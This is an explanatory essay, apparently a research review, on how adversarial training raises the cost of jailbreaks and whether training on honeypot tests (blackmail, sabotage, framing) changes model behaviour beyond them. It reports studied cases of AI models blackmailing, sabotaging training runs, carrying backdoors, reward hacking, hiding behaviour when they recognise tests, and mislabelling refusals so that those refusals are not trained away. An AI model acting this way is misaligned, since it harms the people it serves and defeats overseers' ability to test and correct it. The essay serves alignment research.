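Every defence in these studies fell to enough search, but adversarial fine-tuning may still have made attacks harder. Nasr and colleagues hold defences to a strict standard because security researchers normally assume an attacker with ample computing power, and a defence that falls to a day's work on a cluster of processors is not secure by that standard. They also say that they did not set out to measure how hard each defence was to break. An attack that succeeds 96% of the time after a long search may have needed no extra effort to beat the defence, or a hundred times as much.

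The difference matters because attackers have limited budgets. If an attempt costs $c$ and succeeds with probability $p$, each success costs $c/p$ on average. Suppose an attempt costs 10 cents and a stolen secret is worth $50. A success costs $1.18 at a success rate of 8.5% and $20 at 0.5%, so the attack is profitable at both rates. At 0.1%, a success costs $100 and the attack loses money. But if the attacker can reuse the successful text on 100 other people, the search costs about $1 per victim and the attack is profitable again. Making attacks transfer less well between tasks and users can therefore matter as much as reducing the success rate.

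A lower rate also gives other safeguards more time to work. If each failed attempt has a chance $d$ of getting the attacker blocked, the chance of succeeding before being blocked is

$$\frac{p}{p+(1-p)\,d}$$

If each failed attempt has a $d=5\%$ chance of getting the attacker blocked, an attack that works 10% of the time has a 69% chance of succeeding before the block. That chance falls to 17% for an attack that works 1% of the time, and to 2% for one that works 0.1% of the time. Without blocking, all three attacks would eventually succeed. Blocking no longer helps if the attacker can open new accounts freely or practise on a copy of the model.

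For each amount of computation used in adversarial training, FAR AI's study plots how much computation GCG needs to succeed on 2% of examples. In every model plotted, doubling the defender's computation less than doubled the computation the attacker needed. If the attacker's requirement grew with the square root of the defender's computation, for example, the defender would have to use four times as much to double it. Larger models started from a better position, and Howe and colleagues think the defender could eventually gain the advantage if this trend continues. The comparison also understates the defender's position, because a developer does the training once, while GCG's computation must be repeated for each example it attacks. An attack that works on many examples would cancel this benefit.

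The Go results also show that an attacker needs less than 5% of the defender's computation to learn to win game after game. For humans attacking language models, the best figures come from OpenAI's IH-Challenge contest. They work out to about 91 attempts per broken task on the original model and 444 on the fine-tuned one. By this rough measure, fine-tuning increased the number of attempts needed about fivefold.

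Evidence about how the robustness of commercial models has changed is mostly anecdotal. Gray Swan's chief executive told Kahn (2026), in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*, that contestants broke some open models within minutes in the company's first contest, in 2024, while models from OpenAI and Anthropic took many hours. Skilled contestants could still usually break those models within about a day. He says models have since become substantially more robust and fewer people have the skills to attack them. Gray Swan sells this kind of testing, and he gives no comparable times for current models.

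To measure properly how much effort attacks take, testers would choose the tasks in advance and give several independent attackers increasing budgets of queries, computation and hours of skilled work. They would then plot the share of tasks broken against each kind of budget, for the same model before and after fine-tuning. If attackers needed ten times the budget to break any given share of tasks after fine-tuning, it would have made attacks ten times harder. If the two curves differed only at small budgets, it would have stopped only casual attackers. The testers would also record how often each successful attack works on other tasks and on later days, because a reusable attack takes less effort per victim.

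## Does training on misalignment tests change behaviour outside them?

In a test for misaligned behaviour, the stressor is a scenario that gives the model a motive and an opportunity to blackmail, deceive or sabotage. In one of Anthropic's scenarios, an AI agent reads a company's email and learns that a male employee is about to shut the agent down and is having an affair. The agent fails the test if it uses the affair to blackmail him. Researchers call such a scenario a honeypot because it contains bait.

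Developers can fine-tune a model on honeypots just as they do on jailbreaks, but a fix that covers only the tested cases is less useful for honeypots. Blocking one known jailbreak helps even if others still work, because some attackers would have used it. But hardly anyone will deploy a model in a copy of the blackmail scenario. Developers run that test to estimate how the model would behave in the many situations they can't test. If training only teaches the model not to blackmail people over email, the developer loses a way of detecting misalignment and gains little safety.

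### Training close to the test

Anthropic faced this problem when Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 failed its honeypot tests. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) attribute the failures to safety training that consisted almost entirely of chats without tools. They think that in an unfamiliar agent task, the model fell back on what it had learned in pretraining, the initial training on a vast body of text that includes many stories about dangerous AIs. This explanation fits the finding that Sonnet 4 sabotaged research more often in one test when the prompt gave the AI a name other than Claude.

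Kutasov and colleagues first had Claude generate tens of thousands of honeypots built like the tests, then fine-tuned Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 transcripts in which the assistant did not misbehave. The average failure rate over three tests (blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime) fell only from 22% to 15%. Choosing transcripts by the score of the preference model, which Anthropic used to reward good answers in training, worked even less well. The team suspects that the preference model judged right behaviour in these situations as poorly as Claude did.

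The team then produced better answers to the same kind of scenario. It generated them with an extra instruction in the prompt, for example to think carefully about the role of AI agents and to oppose deception. Like the Gemini team, it left this instruction out of the training data. A larger share of the text in the new answers was about ethics and values, and training on them cut the failure rate to about 3%. The team got similar results when it repeated some of the comparisons with exactly 8,000 transcripts in each dataset, so the amount of data doesn't explain the difference.

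Both datasets include answers that give reasons. In a published sample from the first, the assistant gives its integrity as a reason for refusing to sabotage a rival system, though most of the answer is about ship repairs. The experiment therefore shows the combined benefit of fuller ethical reasoning and whatever else the added instruction improved.

Training on near-copies of the tests did not reduce misbehaviour in held-out automated audits, which cover a much wider range of situations. Anthropic saw something similar in Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model it had trained on these honeypots. The model hardly ever blackmailed anyone in the tests, but in situations far from its training it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had not been trained on the honeypots. The two models differ in other ways too, so the experiments on Sonnet 4 are better evidence.

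### Advice, documents and stories

In the most efficient dataset, a user describes an ethical dilemma they face, where they could reach a reasonable goal by breaking a norm or evading oversight, and the assistant gives careful advice. The dataset contains no honeypots, and the assistant has no tools and nothing to gain.

| Training data for Sonnet 4 | Tokens | Failure rate on honeypots |
| --- | --- | --- |
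| None added | – | 22% |
| Near-copies of the tests, bait refused | 30 million | 15% |
| Near-copies, with fuller ethical reasoning | about 30 million | about 3% |
| The same, more data | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice on users' dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

The advice data matched the largest honeypot dataset with 1/28 as many tokens, and the model trained on it also had the best overall score for misaligned behaviour in an older version of Anthropic's automated audit.

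Claude wrote the advice in several steps. In the last step, it reread each conversation alongside the relevant part of its constitution, Anthropic's document on how Claude should think and behave, and rewrote the answer to fit. Without this step, the failure rate was 19%, almost the same as with no training. The quality of the answers therefore mattered much more than the subject of the conversations.

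Another experiment added documents, rather than conversations, to the training data. Anthropic generated texts that discuss the constitution in the style of blog posts, papers and podcasts, and fictional stories about AIs that behave well. None of the stories targeted blackmail. A model trained on these texts and then on ordinary chats blackmailed in 19% of cases, compared with 65% without the texts. These figures are for blackmail alone, so they aren't comparable with the table. The benefit lasted through later reinforcement learning on a small Claude model, but that training also aimed at harmlessness, so it was unlikely to reverse the benefit.

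More varied reinforcement learning also helped. Kutasov and colleagues took chats containing harmful requests and jailbreaks and, without changing the user's message, added longer system prompts and descriptions of tools that were useless for the task. Scores on the honeypot tests then improved faster during training. They call the effect substantial in their introduction and "small but significant" in their results.

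### Model Spec Midtraining

Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) argue in *Model Spec Midtraining* that a model can draw different lessons from the same examples, and that documents about principles can affect which one it learns. They fine-tuned two copies of a small model on identical chats in which the assistant prefers some cheeses to others, such as cream cheese to Brie. Beforehand, one copy had trained on documents that attributed these preferences to a liking for affordable things, and the other on documents that attributed them to a liking for American things. After fine-tuning, the first copy preferred cheaper art and transport, and the second expressed more pro-American political opinions.

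Model spec midtraining applies this idea to safety. A model spec is a document describing how a model should behave, and midtraining is a stage between pretraining and fine-tuning. Li and colleagues wrote a spec about self-preservation that explains, for example, how fear of being shut down can distort judgment. They trained two open models on documents discussing the spec, then fine-tuned them on simple one-turn conversations consistent with it.

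The researchers tested the models on a very different task to check whether the fix worked beyond the training tests. In this task, the model works as a company's email agent, discovers that the company may replace it, and can leak data or endanger an employee to prevent this.

| Training | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen3-32B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None added | 68% | 54% |
| Conversations with written-out reasoning | 48% | 14% |
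| Documents, then conversations | 5% | 7% |

Training on documents and conversations together worked much better than training on either alone. The format of the tests was new, but the spec addresses the same motives that the scenarios provoke. A spec about self-preservation might not help with an agent tempted to cover up a fraud.

The advantage also shrank with more data. When Li and colleagues increased the fine-tuning set to up to 80,000 examples, Qwen3-32B learned almost as much from conversations with written-out reasoning as from the combined method. The failure rate approached zero with both, so the test could no longer separate them. This comparison used a single training run per setting.

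### Ten failures and several benchmarks at once

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, had AI agents search on their own for training methods to mitigate ten failures, including deception, power seeking, jailbreaks and prompt injection. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and trained open models with 2 to 7 billion parameters. An agent proposed a method, trained the model for about half an hour, saw the scores and tried again, for up to two days. Such a search is very good at finding narrow fixes, so the study needed strong precautions.

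Each failure had three to five benchmarks. For jailbreaks, for instance, one used odd suffixes, another role play and a third rewording. The agents were rewarded by $G$, a geometric mean over the $n$ benchmarks:

$$\text{closed}(b)=\frac{\text{score}_b-\text{baseline}_b}{1-\text{baseline}_b},\qquad G=\Big(\prod_{b=1}^{n}\text{closed}(b)\Big)^{1/n}$$

Here $\text{closed}(b)$ is the share of the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect score that training closes on benchmark $b$. If the score on any one benchmark doesn't improve, $G$ is zero. A method that closes 80% of the gap on two benchmarks and none on a third would have an ordinary average of 53% but $G=0$, while one that closes 30% on all three would have $G=30\%$. As in worst-case training, the agent can't make up for weakness on one test with strength on another.

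The agents never saw the benchmarks' test questions and didn't know that another, held-out benchmark existed. A monitor read their code and rejected methods that used test data. The researchers later confirmed cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. Ten of the 39 built training data that imitated a benchmark's format, but none of those ten ranked in the top three for the failure it targeted.

For all ten failures, the method with the best score also beat the untrained model on the held-out benchmark. Chen and colleagues then used that benchmark to choose which leading method to test further, so Petri provides cleaner evidence. In Petri, one model plays out scenarios with the model under test and another judges the result. The chosen methods improved Petri scores for almost every failure, both on the original models and on larger ones. When agents optimised against only one benchmark, the improvement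 did not generalise.

Another experiment is closer to commercial practice but gives weaker evidence about behaviour outside the tests. Claude Sonnet 5 prepared about 2,400 training examples for an early version of Opus 4.8. Training on them raised the early version's Petri alignment score to 65%, compared with 72% for the released model. Sonnet 5 was optimising that same score, so the result doesn't show how the model behaves outside Petri. Chen and colleagues also didn't test whether any of the gains survive long reinforcement learning on other tasks.

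### Breadth against reasons

These studies can be read in two ways. Training on misalignment tests may fail to change behaviour outside them only when the tests are too alike, in which case a broad enough mixture of stressors would solve the problem, much as varied attacks help against prompt injection. Alternatively, examples of good behaviour may never be enough, and the model may also need to learn the reasons behind that behaviour.

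The automated-researcher study suggests that training on misalignment tests does change behaviour outside them. Most of its methods trained a model on its own selected answers or on simple labels, without a document of principles, and still improved behaviour in audits. However, the failures it studied are ones that researchers already know how to measure, and doing better than an untrained small model is a low bar.

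*Teaching Claude Why* gives the best evidence that giving reasons helps, because its advice conversations covered the same dilemmas with and without the final rewriting, and only the rewritten answers helped much. Li and colleagues tested the question more directly by extending a short list of rules with either explanations of the values behind each rule or an equal length of more detailed rules. Both versions lowered the failure rate, so covering more cases also works, but explanations were better at preventing one fault, in which the model twists a safety rule to justify harm. On Qwen2.5-32B, this fault fell from 20% to 2% with explanations and to 12% with extra rules.

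Teaching principles without examples looks much less promising. Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, trained models on documents about a fictional shipping charter with seven rules, then fine-tuned them on decisions that demonstrated five. The models followed those five almost perfectly. GLM-4.5-Air, the largest model, followed the other two 53% of the time, compared with 19% without the documents. For a smaller model, the documents raised the rate from 26% to 37%. The gains shrank when the researchers removed worked examples of the two rules from the documents and left only descriptions.

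The learned motive was also fragile. In another version of the experiment, every fine-tuning example was consistent with both the charter and profit-seeking, and the model that had read about the charter then chose it over profit 90% of the time. When Baines and colleagues replaced 2% of the examples (164 of 8,192) with ones that favoured profit, the rate fell to 13%, although the model still endorsed the charter in conversation. A few badly graded tasks in a developer's real training data could have the same effect. The setting is artificial, and Baines and colleagues caution that companies may use better methods than the published ones.

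A model can state a principle that has little influence on what it does. Models that learn to reward hack, meaning to exploit flaws in how a task is scored, sometimes start to misbehave in unrelated ways. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) tried to prevent this by first training Llama-3.3-70B on 56,000 documents that present reward hacking as a useful way to find bugs. The model adopted this view and defended it in debate. But after it learned to reward hack, it was more misaligned than models that had never seen the documents, with misalignment scores of 0.37 to 0.55 across runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36. Telling the model during reinforcement learning that hacking was acceptable did prevent the spread. Jose and Stastny think documents can create a new association but do not easily override an existing one, such as the link between cheating and being a bad character.

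Kutasov and colleagues considered the same danger for the constitution. Their models that recalled the constitution better also blackmailed less, which the researchers take as a sign that the models had absorbed its content. But larger document sets probably improved both recall and behaviour, so the correlation doesn't show that one led to the other.

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) reports the clearest negative result. It follows up on a finding from *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), by Tice and colleagues, that models behave better after training on documents about well-behaved AIs, even when those documents come only in the last tenth of pretraining. OpenAI trained one copy of a model similar to its o4-mini on 230,000 documents about AIs that choose well, and another on the same number about AIs that choose badly. It then trained both copies with reinforcement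 learning on mathematics and programming, without safety training.

The two copies that had read documents differed as expected on multiple-choice questions resembling those documents. They scored about the same on most of the chat tests, where both did as well as or better than a copy that had read neither set. The three copies did not differ significantly on average across tests of the model as an agent. Blackmail was one of only two chat tests that separated the first two copies, and the good examples helped there. Anthropic's drop from 65% to 19% is also for blackmail, so it may overstate how much documents improve behaviour in general.

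The evidence as a whole supports combining reasons with varied examples. Reasons let a model learn more from each example, but it still needs examples from many kinds of situation. None of these studies varies the breadth of examples and the use of reasons independently, so how far one can substitute for the other is unknown.

### Behaviour that training hides

A low failure rate could also mean that the behaviour remains but the test no longer triggers it. The best-known warning about this is *Sleeper Agents* (2024), by Hubinger and colleagues. According to the summary in *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), they planted harmful behaviour that a specific trigger sets off. They found that it could survive safety training, and that adversarial training sometimes taught the model to recognise the trigger better and so hide the behaviour.

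Suppose a model misbehaves whenever its input contains a particular trigger, and also on 10% of inputs that merely resemble the trigger. The developer doesn't know the trigger, so the search for failures finds only the ones on similar inputs. Training on these failures can teach the model to distinguish the trigger from similar inputs more accurately. The measured failure rate then falls from 10% to zero, but the model still misbehaves every time the real trigger appears.

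Later work makes it seem less certain that such behaviour persists. *Sleeper agent backdoor results are messy* describes a replication in which Llama models with 8 and 70 billion parameters learned to repeat a hateful sentence after a certain tag. Fine-tuning on ordinary helpful answers mostly removed the behaviour from one 70-billion-parameter version but not from the other two. Fine-tuning on answers in the style of a pirate stopped it in all three. One 8-billion-parameter model kept the behaviour after both treatments. The results depended on details such as the optimiser (the algorithm that updates the parameters), and some were the opposite of the original findings.

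The hateful sentence came back when the researchers trained the pirate-speaking model to speak normally again, which makes the pirate result less reassuring. In some other runs, the sentence disappeared and then returned as the same training continued. The replication casts doubt on how durable planted behaviour is, but it did not include adversarial training, so it doesn't show whether that training teaches a model to hide the behaviour.

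Hidden behaviour can arise without a deliberately planted trigger. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on a mixture of 20% insecure code and 80% harmless chats. Training on insecure code alone makes such models give malicious answers on many unrelated subjects. After training on the mixture, GPT-4o gave such answers to standard test questions less than 0.4% of the time, but 22.3% of the time when the prompt asked for the answer in the format of a Python string, which resembles the training code. Models fine-tuned first on insecure code and then on up to 10,000 harmless chats could also pass the standard tests but fail when the prompt contained cues from code.

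This is a particular problem for repairs made after a failed test. If an earlier stage of training caused the misbehaviour, the developer should test with prompts that resemble that stage as well as prompts that resemble the repair.

### New scenarios and test recognition

Anthropic's newer models have been tested on scenarios that their training was not designed to cover. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) searched for new failures, adjusting the scenarios against some of the models as they went. In one scenario, a founder closing his company asks the agent to help hide a $35,000 payment to himself. The agent altered company records in 8 of 20 runs with Claude Opus 4.6, 1 of 20 with Opus 4.8 and none with Sonnet 4.6. Several models from other companies did so in 17 or more. With only 20 runs, even a model with no failures could have a true failure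 rate of up to about 16%.

Claude did worse in another experiment, in which Lynch and colleagues asked models to label whether another AI had followed its operator's instructions. The AI had refused on ethical grounds, so the right label was "non-compliant", but the researchers told the models that this label would be used to train such refusals away. Opus 4.8 gave the wrong label in 74.4% of cases, compared with 3.3% when it was told that the "compliant" label would have that effect instead. In their written reasoning, some models acknowledged the refusal and then mislabelled it to protect behaviour they judged to be right.

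Lynch and colleagues chose cases that Claude models tend to care about, and they did not test which part of training produced the mislabelling. Still, training on ethical reasoning could plausibly encourage this failure, and a blackmail test would never reveal it. A stricter definition of the labels cut Opus 4.8's errors to below 10%.

Good scores on any of these tests have a rival explanation, which is that the model recognises the test. Let $s$ be the share of test runs in which it does so. The measured failure rate is then

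$$m = s\,m_{\text{seen}} + (1-s)\,m_{\text{unseen}}$$

where $m_{\text{seen}}$ and $m_{\text{unseen}}$ are its failure rates when it does and does not recognise the test. Suppose a model never misbehaves when it recognises a test and misbehaves 30% of the time otherwise. If training raises $s$ from 25% to 90%, the measured rate falls from 22.5% to 3%. That is almost exactly the fall Anthropic measured with its improved honeypot data, and in this invented case the model would be just as dangerous in real use as before.

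Sonnet 4 finished pretraining before Anthropic published the blackmail scenario, so the model couldn't have remembered it. It could still have learned what a honeypot looks like from thousands of similar scenarios. The effect of the advice data is harder to explain this way, because the data contain no honeypots but training on them still improved audit results. But audits use invented scenarios too, so a model that became warier of anything artificial would do better on both honeypots and audits.

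Researchers can check the model's written reasoning for signs that it recognises a test. In their experiments on larger models, Chen and colleagues rejected any training method that made the model more aware of being tested. Lynch and colleagues picked their main examples from runs in which the model didn't mention a test, but noted that it might recognise one without mentioning it.

Recognising a test doesn't always improve a model's behaviour, either. Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly sabotaged a fictional training run in 11 of 20 trials, and it was the model that most often said the scenario might be a test. It sabotaged the run in 7 of the 12 trials where it said this and in 4 of the other 8. A model that treats a scenario as fiction may misbehave as part of the role. If so, training that makes tests easier to recognise could raise the measured rate of misbehaviour.

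More realistic tests reduce the problem. OpenAI built one of its chat tests from real ChatGPT conversations, with identifying details removed, that tend to draw out deception, and had the model write the next reply. On this test, the copy trained on stories of well-behaved AIs scored about the same as the copy trained on stories of badly behaved ones.
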